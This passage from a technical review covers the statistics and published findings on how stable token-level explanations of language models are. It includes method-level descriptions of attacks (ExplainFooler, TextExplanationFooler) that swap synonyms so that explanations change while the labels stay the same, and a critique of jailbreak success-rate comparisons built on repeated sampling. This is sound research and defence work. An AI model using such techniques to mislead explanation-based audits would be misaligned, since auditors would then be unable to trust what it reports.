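"Paired" can also refer either to pairing each original text with its changed version or to pairing one model with another. Zhang and colleagues call their bootstrap paired in the first sense, because it keeps each text together with its changed version, as computing a flip rate requires. They applied identical changes to every model, so their data would also support a comparison that pairs the models. In that comparison, the relevant r is the correlation between the differences, which may be lower because instability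 common to both models cancels.

The design effect also helps in planning. With r = 0.3, making 18 changes to each of 200 texts gives as much information as about 590 independent cases. Making nine changes to each of 400 texts gives as much as about 1,060, although both designs have 3,600 cases and take nearly the same amount of computation. Changes to a single text can't give more information than 1/r independent cases, or about three in this example, no matter how many are made.

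### Small samples

With few texts, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow even when the texts are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. The usual formula, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, gave intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time. They did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer, and the bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

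The problem is clearest when results are extreme. If the top token never changes in 20 texts, every resample also contains no changes, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, runs from 0 to 0.16, which is much more reasonable for 20 texts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the data. Of the methods they tested, only the Bayesian ones had the right coverage in small samples for paired comparisons and grouped questions.

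These warnings also apply to larger studies, because the relevant sample may be much smaller than the number of texts. In Yang and Liu's undefended model, at most one review in eight keeps its label under triggers. With 200 reviews, a flip rate computed only on those that keep their labels would then use at most 25. A study with ten triggers or five training runs also has a small sample for any claim about triggers or training runs in general.

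McNemar's exact test remains valid with few texts but has little power to detect a difference. If the two systems' results differ on only five texts, even a 5–0 split gives p = 0.06. An 8–2 split gives p = 0.11, although the approximate formula gives 0.06.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the simpler methods are safe. Kotawala's simulations suggest that the paired bootstrap works well with 500 independent questions, so it should be adequate for Yang and Liu's 872 reviews.

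### Many comparisons

A study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Comparing every pair of six models on three datasets takes 45 tests. If all the models were equally stable and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be about 90%.

Holm's method is a standard correction. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the analyst stops and treats that one and all the remaining ones as not significant. Here is an invented example with four comparisons:

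| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant |
| 0.040 | 0.05 | Not significant, because the previous one failed |

The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, so only the first would count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and never finds fewer differences.

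Chandrahas applied it to the accuracy of nine language models on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs. One of these was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the top two models at the time. The test was unpaired because only overall accuracy was public. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

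The correction also raises the number of resamples a study needs. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. If there are 60 comparisons, the first threshold is 0.0008, so no comparison could pass. Using more resamples easily fixes this, since resampling existing scores takes almost no computation.

A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison the analyst made, not just the published ones. In a stability study, the analyst can easily repeat the test with another attribution method, another value of k for the top-k overlap or another rule for ties. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids most of these extra comparisons. Yang and Liu's results remain significant after the correction. Three systems and two measures give six comparisons, and multiplying a p-value of 0.001 by six gives 0.006, which is still below 0.01.

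### How many texts are needed

A test can also miss a real difference. In Koehn's experiment, one translation system scored 2.0 BLEU points higher than another on the full 30,000 sentences, but only 65 of the 100 small test sets showed a significant difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Kotawala gives the number of texts that a paired comparison needs:

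N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) σ / δ)²

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the per-text differences. The number 1.96 belongs to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. If the two systems give different results on a quarter of the texts, as in the opening example, the formula gives:

| Difference in flip rate | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 780 |
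| 0.02 | 4,900 |

A study with 200 texts can therefore reliably detect a difference of about 0.10, but not a much smaller one. If it finds no significant difference, the systems may still differ by 0.05. For RoE and DoD, the analyst has to estimate σ from a pilot study. If the data contain several results per text, the analyst can apply the formula to each text's average difference.

Common tools make it easy to get this number wrong. Many calculators assume unpaired samples, and some textbooks suggest correcting for pairing by multiplying the calculator's answer by one minus the correlation between the systems. Kotawala shows that this correction gives about half the correct number with three of five widely used formulas and programs. In one example, it gave 515 instead of 1,028.

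Kotawala also applied the formula to public leaderboards that rank language models by accuracy, and called a gap unresolved if the benchmark had fewer questions than N* for a gap of that size. Of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of two points or less. On another, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

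Grouping the 12,032 questions by their 14 subjects raised that number to six. Detecting the largest gap, 6.6 points between the fourth and fifth models, would take 432 questions if all were independent but 13,621 after correcting for the grouping. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but each subject had about 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5. Even small correlations matter when groups are large, as they are when one trigger precedes hundreds of reviews.

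An unresolved gap isn't evidence that two systems are equal, and such a gap can even be statistically significant. The HellaSwag gap had p = 0.049 with about half the questions the formula requires. If the true gap equaled the observed gap, repeating the experiment would give a significant result only about half the time.

### Comparing like with like

All of these methods deal with random variation, so they can't help if the two numbers measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this argument about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. With enough patients, the difference would be highly significant but would not show that the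 new treatment is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the most promising one complied. The second generated one response to each request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 attempts.

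Stability studies can make the same mistake by comparing one system's worst case across several triggers with another system's result on a single trigger. If each trigger independently changes the top token in 30% of texts, at least one of five triggers changes it in 83%, so two identical systems would appear to differ greatly. Using triggers made for only one of the systems causes a similar mismatch, as does measuring flip rates only on texts whose labels stay the same.

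The second part of the argument concerns measurement error. Most studies of attacks use a judge, often another language model, to decide whether each response complied. The comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose both systems comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. The measured compliance rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge tends to miss harmful responses from one system and wrongly flag harmless responses from the other.

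A stability study measures each system with an attribution method, which may work less well on one system than on another. This threatens the result of Zhang and colleagues more than the width of their intervals does. If ties were more common in the large language models than in BERT, the leftmost-word rule would account for part of the gap between them. The gap is so large that ties may not explain all of it. Resampling cannot settle the question, but counting the ties for each model would.

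Random variation in the outputs can also differ between systems. Weng and colleagues reran each unchanged prompt three times, measured how often the verdict differed, and subtracted this rate from the flip rate under rewording. For attributions, the analyst can subtract the flip rate under random prefixes. The test should then compare the two systems' excess flip rates. The excess for each text is the change under the trigger minus the average change under random prefixes. The paired bootstrap works on these values without modification.

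If a system has a flip rate of 0.80 under random prefixes, subtracting that rate leaves an excess of at most 0.20, so the original rates are also worth looking at.

### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison of two systems, and repeat the test, if the study gives them:

- the number of texts on which the top token changed under both systems, only the first, only the second, and neither (for RoE and DoD, the average and standard deviation of the per-text differences)
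- the difference between the systems with its 95% interval, as well as the p-value
- the name of the test, whether it paired the systems, what it resampled and how many times
- the numbers of texts, changes per text, triggers and training runs
- which system each trigger was made for, and how the study combined results from several triggers
- every comparison made, including those left out of the main results, and the correction applied
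- the smallest difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting
- for each system, the flip rate under random prefixes, the share of tied top tokens and the share of texts that kept their label
- the score of every text under every system and trigger, in a file that others can download

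## What published measurements have found

The most direct figures on how often the top word changes come from Zhang and colleagues. They tested two BERT-type models and four left-to-right models on 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), news items on four topics (AG News) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). They changed each text in 18 ways, using six kinds of change at three strengths, for a total of 64,800 cases. None of the changes was an attack, and all the scores came from leave-one-out.

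| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate | Label unchanged | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
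| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the BERT-type models and 0.125, or 73% lower, for the left-to-right models. The gap is almost the same when only cases where the label stayed the same are counted, and the overlap of the top five words follows the same pattern.

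Among the left-to-right models, larger ones gave more stable attributions, but the gain depended on the type of text. Nearly all of the improvement between the two Qwen models came from the news items, and on short reviews the two were practically equal. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leave-one-out explanation takes 64 times as much computation with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters as with BERT, and 636 times as much with Llama 70B. They recommend the largest model for audits and compliance work.

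### Flip rates by type of change

| Change | BERT-type models | Left-to-right models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Swapping or deleting characters | about 0.62 | about 0.15 |
| Synonyms and round-trip translation | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |

The figures for characters are rough estimates inferred from the overall averages, assuming that all six kinds of change count equally. Zhang and colleagues give only the difference between the two groups (72% to 74%).

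The stronger changes are more severe than ordinary typos. At the highest setting, one character in five changes, which damages about two thirds of five-letter words (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). At the lowest setting, 5%, the word-level changes leave reviews of fewer than 20 words untouched, because the number of words to change is rounded down. Many SST-2 reviews are that short. An unchanged text can't produce a flip, so these reviews lower the SST-2 figures for every model.

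The flip rate of about 0.03 for round-trip translation is hard to believe when deleting words gives 0.83. Translating a long review into German and back changes the wording and often the length, so the top word should fairly often move or disappear, whether the code compares words or positions. The low rate suggests that many texts came back unchanged, perhaps because the translation step sometimes failed and returned the original. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many texts each change left identical. Until someone checks this, the low rates for paraphrases are weak evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

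The comparison with LIME used 180 cases, all from BERT on SST-2. The top word changed in 74.4% of cases with LIME and 58.9% with leave-one-out. The top-five overlap was 0.513 for LIME and 0.549 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out's top word changed much more often in this subset than in the full set of changes for the same model and dataset, where the rate was 41.3%. Zhang and colleagues say only that the subset differs from the full set. Excluding synonym and translation changes from the full set would raise its rate to about 60%, so the subset may have contained mostly the disruptive changes.

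LIME's random sampling may account for part of its higher rate. More importantly, the comparison included no left-to-right model. It shows that BERT's top word is unstable under two methods, but the evidence for the larger models' advantage still comes only from leave-one-out.

### Had the BERT-type models learned the task?

Zhang and colleagues report that the share of cases in which RoBERTa kept its label was 1.000 on all three datasets. Each dataset had 3,600 cases, so after allowing for rounding, at most one label changed in each. BERT had the same share on SST-2. Llama 70B, which has over 500 times as many parameters, changed its label in about 1.5% of cases.

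A score of 1.000 is suspicious when the changes include deleting a fifth of the words. Some of those deletions must have removed a "not" or the only word of criticism in a short review, and a working classifier should sometimes change its label in those cases. A classifier that gave every text the same label would also score 1.000.

This can happen when a model's classification layer was never trained. The standard BERT-base and RoBERTa-base files contain no trained sentiment or topic classifier. Software that loads them for classification adds a final layer with random weights, which must then be trained on the task. Without that training, the model gives nearly the same probabilities for every text. Deleting a word changes them by tiny, meaningless amounts, so the top-ranked word changes easily.

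Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they fine-tuned the two models, and they give no accuracy figures for any of the six. They write that such models met accuracy thresholds in Workday's personnel and compliance work, where auditors objected because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag. This suggests that Workday has trained models of this type, but not that the benchmark used them.

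Other evidence weakens the suspicion. A trained RoBERTa's confidence can be very steady. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, described below, it stayed at an average of 0.98 with up to four words replaced, although their search discarded any version that changed the label. The low flip rate after synonym replacement is also hard to explain if the scores are meaningless, unless that step left most texts unchanged too. Accuracy figures would settle the question, because a constant classifier would be right on about half the reviews and a quarter of the news items. If the two models were untrained, the 73% difference would be meaningless, but the figures for the four larger models would still be valid.

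Even with properly trained models, the comparison wouldn't show that left-to-right processing makes attributions stable, because the smallest left-to-right model tested has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues called the advantage architectural in an earlier version of the study, but they dropped that claim in the July 2026 version and list the size difference as a limitation. A fairer test would be easy to run, since the smallest GPT-2 model works from left to right and is about the size of RoBERTa.

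Ties caused by very high confidence could also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues computed the flip rate for unchanged labels partly to rule out such an effect, but this doesn't remove it, because the most confident predictions are the most likely to keep their labels.

### Rewording and embedding noise

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested attribution in conversations where a model had given an unsafe reply, by trying to identify which user turns, and which passages within them, contained the evidence for the failure. It scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed evidence and false hits. When the researchers paraphrased each user turn and left the model's turns unchanged, F1 for whole turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9, with a 95% interval for the loss of 8.9 to 21.5 points. F1 for passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

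These scores compare the attribution with human-readable evidence labels, not with the attribution before the paraphrase. They therefore measure lost accuracy, and an attribution could change a good deal without becoming less accurate. Still, the 15-point loss from paraphrasing is another reason to doubt the 0.03 flip rate for round-trip translation, though the tasks are very different.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed a method for left-to-right models with stability as one of its aims. The score of token i for the next token is

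scoreᵢ = Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the output position through all the layers, adjusted for the size of the vectors the attention carries. Sᵢ measures how fast the gradient changes as the token's vector changes (its curvature), and can detect influence where the gradient is zero. Iᵢ is the change in the model's next-token probabilities when the token is masked. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

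For the noise test, Pramanik and colleagues added small random numbers to the tokens' vectors several times and took the standard deviation of each token's score. For the rewording test, they turned active sentences into passive ones, or the reverse, matched the words and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The main text names Phi-3 Medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, as the model for these tests. They also tested parts of the method separately:

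| Version | Variation under noise (lower is steadier) | Correlation between active and passive |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.025 | 0.91 |
| Masking term only | 0.022 | 0.70 |
| Attention term only | 0.031 | 0.72 |
| Curvature term only | 0.087 | 0.54 |

The full method is clearly the best under rewording. Under noise, masking alone had a lower sensitivity, at 0.022, despite the claim that the full method has the lowest. The difference is too small to matter, because Pramanik and colleagues say only that the standard deviation between runs was below 0.04, and both figures are smaller than that limit. Halving every score would also halve the variation under noise, so the versions are comparable only if their scores have the same typical size.

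A correlation of 0.91 is high, but it doesn't show how often the top-ranked word changes, because the top two words can swap places with little effect on it. The correlation also excludes words that appear only in the passive sentence, such as "was" and "by", even if one of them ranks first.

Pramanik and colleagues also varied the settings for generating text, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. On Llama 70B, HETA's quality scores changed by at most 0.8%, compared with 2.1% to 3.4% for nine other methods. The evaluation therefore doesn't depend much on those settings, but this test doesn't show what happens when someone changes the input.

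### Attacks on the explanation

An older line of work looked for the worst case, with edits that change the attribution as much as possible without changing the label.

Sinha and colleagues published an attack called ExplainFooler in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by leave-one-out.
2. Starting with the most important word, try up to 50 words with similar meanings. Each must be the same part of speech and leave the meaning of the sentence roughly intact.
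3. Discard every version that changes the predicted label, and compute the attribution for the rest.
4. Keep the version whose attribution differs most from the original, then move on to the next word, up to half of the text.

In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a sometimes exasperating film" and finally "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative, but the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. At such low confidence, the words may well affect the model's output differently, so some of the change in its explanation could be correct.

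The targets were DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a BERT model that the researchers had trained on adversarial examples. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the original and changed attributions for integrated gradients on SST-2, with negative values counted as zero. In each pair, the first number is for the most damaging version and the second is for one chosen at random.

| Share of words replaced | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
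|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.36 |

The attack worked, but random word replacement would have produced more than half of its effect. With up to 10% of the words replaced, the correlation between DistilBERT's attributions before and after the attack fell by 0.35 from 1, and random replacement alone accounts for 0.20 of that. For RoBERTa, it accounts for 0.19 of the 0.36 drop. LIME gave similar results, although part of its drop may again be sampling noise.

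The adversarially trained model had the least stable attributions of the three. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion by Ju and colleagues that such models should process similar texts in similar ways. But Sinha and colleagues didn't test the same BERT model without the extra training, so the cause could be something else about BERT. The edits were also more noticeable than intended. Perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model scores as less natural, rose from 131 for the original SST-2 reviews to about 287 for the edited versions used against DistilBERT.

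Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced a similar attack, TextExplanationFooler, which differs mainly in the order in which it tries the words. It blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much this changes the attribution, regardless of the effect on the prediction. It then tries 15 synonyms for each word, starting with the highest-ranked. The attacker needs to see only the model's outputs and the explanations.

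Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on five datasets, from small recurrent networks to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they report accuracy. BERT, for example, got 94.2% on AG News and 82.2% on a set of short film reviews. In one news item, they changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The model still chose "World" with a confidence of 0.97, but the correlation between the attribution scores before and after the changes fell below 0.2.

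Most of the results are curves showing how the correlation between the original and new attributions changes as more words are replaced, up to 40%. For integrated gradients on a recurrent network, the area under the curve was 0.01 for the attack and 0.14 for random synonyms in random places. An attribution that never changed would have an area of 0.40, so random edits caused much of the drop here too. Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing which word to replace.

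Edits made for one model and attribution method also worked on others, though less well than edits made for the target. The researchers also compiled fixed lists of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "wicked" for "bad", which lowered the correlation without access to the model under attack. Such a list resembles a universal trigger, except that it replaces words instead of adding them. In BERT, attention weights were easier to disturb in later layers than in earlier ones. Yang and Liu's score uses attention from the final layer, so it may be more fragile than a score that draws on the whole network, although they combine the weights with gradients and used a different model.

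### Dividing by the size of the edit

Both attacks can exaggerate fragility by making large edits. Ivankay and colleagues proposed the fragility measure k, introduced earlier, to correct for this. For two sets of scores with a Pearson correlation of r, and two texts with a similarity of s on a scale from 0 to 1, a single edit gives

k = ((1 − r)/2) / (1 − s)

In the earlier example, where "hit" replaced "press", r was −0.05 and s was 0.98, so k is about 26. (The published value is 30, because the researchers didn't round first.)

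The measure is sensible, but it becomes unstable for very small edits, where it matters most. A similarity that rounds to 0.98 can lie anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985, and k goes from 21 to 35 over that range. For these edits, k therefore depends heavily on the separate model that judges similarity.

The model that scores similarity can also be wrong. The attack in this study, TransformerExplanationAttack, takes replacement words from a language model that fills in blanks, so they fit the context but may not be synonyms. In one sports report, it changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers". The similarity score was 0.97, but Ben Roethlisberger played for the Steelers, so the new headline pits him against his own team. It seems reasonable for the explanation to change in that case.

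Across the full range of edit sizes, the new attack produced k values mostly 30% to 50% higher than TextExplanationFooler's when sentence models measured similarity. They were 50% to 150% higher when the measure used perplexity instead. The classifiers were the same six types, and the largest, RoBERTa, had 125 million parameters.

### Which combinations have figures

The studies above and Yang and Liu's experiments cover only part of the possible ground:

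| Change to the input | BERT-type and other small classifiers | Left-to-right models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise inside the text | Zhang and colleagues: flip rates of 0.465 and 0.475 | Zhang and colleagues: flip rates of 0.083 to 0.150 |
| Edits chosen to change the explanation | Sinha and colleagues and both papers by Ivankay and colleagues: correlations | No figures |
| An adversarial prefix | No figures | Yang and Liu: 48% agreement on GPT-2 medium |
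| A random or harmless prefix | No figures | No figures |

The results in different rows are hard to combine. A flip rate of 0.125 means 87.5% agreement, but only at the output position, so it isn't comparable with Yang and Liu's 48%. The models, attribution methods and input changes also differ. The attacks on small classifiers suggest that a deliberate search disrupts attributions more than random edits do, so the larger models' low flip rates under noise aren't a reliable estimate for triggers.

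The figures from Caraker and colleagues don't fill any of these gaps, because they changed the model's weights and left the input alone.

None of the token-ranking results reported here covers a leading model of 2026. The newest models with flip rates are Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and the only model with agreement figures under triggers is GPT-2 medium, from 2019. Leave-one-out would be enough to get such results for a newer model that returns label probabilities. A 20-word review takes 21 calls without a trigger and 24 with a three-word trigger, so testing 200 reviews both ways would take 9,000 calls. A random-prefix control would add 4,800 calls for each prefix tested.

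## Training for stable attributions and proving limits on their change

Ivankay and colleagues point out that finding the edit that changes an attribution most would require checking every text close to the original, which isn't feasible. If an attacker may replace just eight particular words of a review, with 15 candidates for each, there are about 2.6 billion versions. An attack program tries only a tiny fraction of them, so a better program may find an edit that changes the attribution more, as Ivankay and colleagues' newer attack did on the same types of classifier.

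Researchers have trained models whose attributions change less under attack, and have proved limits on this change that hold for every attack of a given kind. Most of this work concerns images.

### Why attributions jump

Gradient-based attributions depend on the slope of the model's output, and the slope can change sharply even where the output is almost flat. Take an invented model whose input is a single number:

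f(x) = 0.95 + 0.001 sin(1000x)

A model whose confidence is 0.95 + 0.001 sin(1000x) stays between 0.949 and 0.951 for every input x. Its attribution, measured as the slope cos(1000x), reverses from 1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.00314, although the confidence is 0.95 at both points.

What matters here is curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, derive a limit for an attribution g and any input change δ of size at most ε:

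‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξε

Here ξ is the largest singular value of the attribution's gradient, which measures how fast the attribution changes in its most sensitive direction. If ξ is 4 and the attacker can move the input by 0.1, the attribution can move by at most 0.4. The limit held in more than 10 million attacks on image classifiers, but it assumes that the attribution changes linearly over the whole range. In the example above, the curvature at x = 0 is zero, so the formula predicts no change even though the slope reverses nearby.

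Leave-one-out is less prone to this problem because each score is the difference between two confidences. If an edit changes neither confidence by more than 0.01, the score can't change by more than 0.02, though tokens with nearly equal scores can still switch ranks.

### Comparing clean and attacked attributions during training

The most direct remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss(x) + λ max D(g(x), g(x + δ))

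D measures the difference between the clean and the attacked attribution, the maximum is over small changes δ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each training step, the program searches for the small change that most disturbs the attribution, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the disturbance.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, compared several trained models on small photographs. They attacked the integrated gradients of each one and compared the rankings before and after:

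| Training | Top-k overlap | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Against attacks on the prediction only | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Penalty on the distance between attributions | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on the angle between attributions | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Training the model to keep its predictions stable, without using attributions, produced more than half of the largest improvement in overlap. The angle penalty did clearly better than the distance penalty, perhaps because rankings depend on the relative sizes of the scores and not on their overall scale.

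*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) applied this kind of training to text, using medical data such as patients' reviews of drugs. One patient wrote of an antidepressant, "i didn't feel much better or happier". With a standard classifier, changing "happier" to "anything" gave an attribution with a cosine similarity of −0.32 to the original, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The model's confidence stayed at 1.0. With a classifier trained by comparing attributions, the attack changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", and the similarity was 0.79. With ordinary adversarial training, it was only −0.05. This is a single review, chosen to illustrate the method, so the typical gain may be smaller.

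### A comparison of training methods

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared six ways of reducing curvature. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer), from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. For 500 images per model, they searched for the small change to each image that turned its attribution furthest from the original direction.

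Their sensitivity score is roughly 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the clean and attacked attributions. It runs from 0 to 2. A score of 0.61 corresponds to about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. These results are for plain gradients:

| Training method | ResNet accuracy | ResNet sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Standard |
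| Smoother activation function from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Standard |
| Smoother activation function after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Standard |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times as long |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | Extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | Extra forward and backward pass |
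| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Standard |

An activation function is a simple function that a network applies to its internal numbers. The slope of the usual one, ReLU, jumps at zero, and a smoother version makes that change gradual. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss.

The third row has the lowest sensitivity for both models, but its ResNet is only 10% accurate, which is chance for ten classes. Accuracy fell that far because swapping the activation function after training changed what every layer computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that attributions can look most robust only once accuracy has collapsed in this way. Reports of stability should therefore include the model's accuracy.

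A higher learning rate is the method that Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend. A simple case shows why it reduces curvature. If the loss near its minimum is a parabola with curvature a, then one step of training with learning rate η changes a parameter's distance w from the minimum to

w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

Training with learning rate η can't settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step would move the parameters farther from it. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers that limit from 200 to 20. The limit applies to curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between the two, but only on average, near the end of training, and under an assumption about the layers that they checked on one small network.

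The comparison probably favours this method somewhat. The other methods all used the lower base learning rate, because several of them fail at higher ones, so part of its accuracy advantage may come from a better-chosen learning rate. The methods' ranking also changed with the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of smaller photographs, training on attacked images reduced the sensitivity of a smaller ResNet from 0.35 to 0.18, while the higher learning rate reduced it only to 0.24. The gradient penalty, among the best methods on Imagenette, raised sensitivity to 0.57. None of the six methods penalises differences between clean and attacked attributions, so we can't tell from this study whether the benefits of that approach outweigh its drawbacks.

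The gains often didn't carry over to attributions based on attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to the fact that attention weights sum to one. An attack can shift most of that total from one token to another when the weights can concentrate on a single token, but it can't move them far if they must stay nearly equal. Higher learning rates allow more concentration. In the transformer, the gradient penalty raised the sensitivity of final-layer attention from 0.14 to 0.23. A method that combines attention with gradients, the closest in the study to Yang and Liu's score, had a sensitivity of 0.03 with or without the penalty.

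### Proving that altered words will appear in the explanation

Training can lower the measured sensitivity, but a stronger attack may still raise it. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a limit that no attack of the kind they consider can break. It applies to a classifier that works by voting:

1. Draw many random subsets of the text's d words, each with k words, and mask the rest.
2. Let the base model label each subset.
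3. Return the label with the most votes.

The attribution reuses the votes. The score of word i for a label is

scoreᵢ = (1/d) × (share of the subsets containing word i that voted for the label)

The scores add up to the label's share of all votes. They rank the words in the same order as the voting classifier's Shapley values, which would take far more runs of the model to compute.

The proof assumes an attacker who alters up to T words and succeeds in changing the label. Only subsets that contain an altered word can change their vote, so the altered words' scores for the new label must rise. The proof gives a lower bound on how many altered words appear among the e highest-scoring words after the attack.

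The simplest case has one word per subset. Suppose eight words of a ten-word review vote "negative" and two vote "positive", and the attacker may alter four words. To win outright, the attacker must switch four votes from "negative" to "positive", which makes the vote 6 to 4. Six words then have the top score of 0.1 for "positive", and only two of them are unaltered, so any top five must include at least three of the four altered words.

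With two words per subset there are 45 pairs, and unaltered words can gain score by sharing a pair with an altered one. Suppose all 45 pairs vote "negative" and the attacker again alters four words:

- The attacker has to change at least half of the votes. Each changed pair adds 1/90 to the score of each of its words, so the altered words gain at least 0.25 in total.
- An unaltered word belongs to nine pairs, four of which contain an altered word. It can gain at most 4/90, or 0.044.
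- Suppose only one altered word appeared in the top five. No word can score more than 0.1, so the other three would share at least 0.15, and one of them would score at least 0.05. That is more than any unaltered word can score, so it would have to be in the top five as well.

At least two altered words must therefore appear in the list. The same argument cannot show that three must appear, because two altered words in the list could account for 0.2 of the 0.25, leaving an average of 0.025 for the other two, which is less than 0.044.

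Smaller subsets thus give stronger guarantees but give the base model less context. Wang and Jia keep 20% of the words, or about four in a typical short film review.

The guarantee ensures that when an attack changes the label, the explanation also changes, and that the change points to the attacker's words. This is almost the opposite of high agreement. It is useful to someone investigating an attack, but not to an auditor who wants the highlights to stay the same when the decision does, because it covers only attacks that change the label.

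### Certified results and their cost

Wang and Jia print their certified figures for images, where the pieces are square patches instead of words. The explanation lists the top 5% of patches. These are the average shares of altered patches that are certain to be on the list:

| Images | 1 patch altered | 3 patches altered | 5 patches altered | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 72% |
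| ImageNette | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 94% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 70% |

For text, the certified share rises with the length of the list and falls with the number of altered words. Because the votes come from a sample of subsets, these guarantees hold with 99% confidence rather than certainty.

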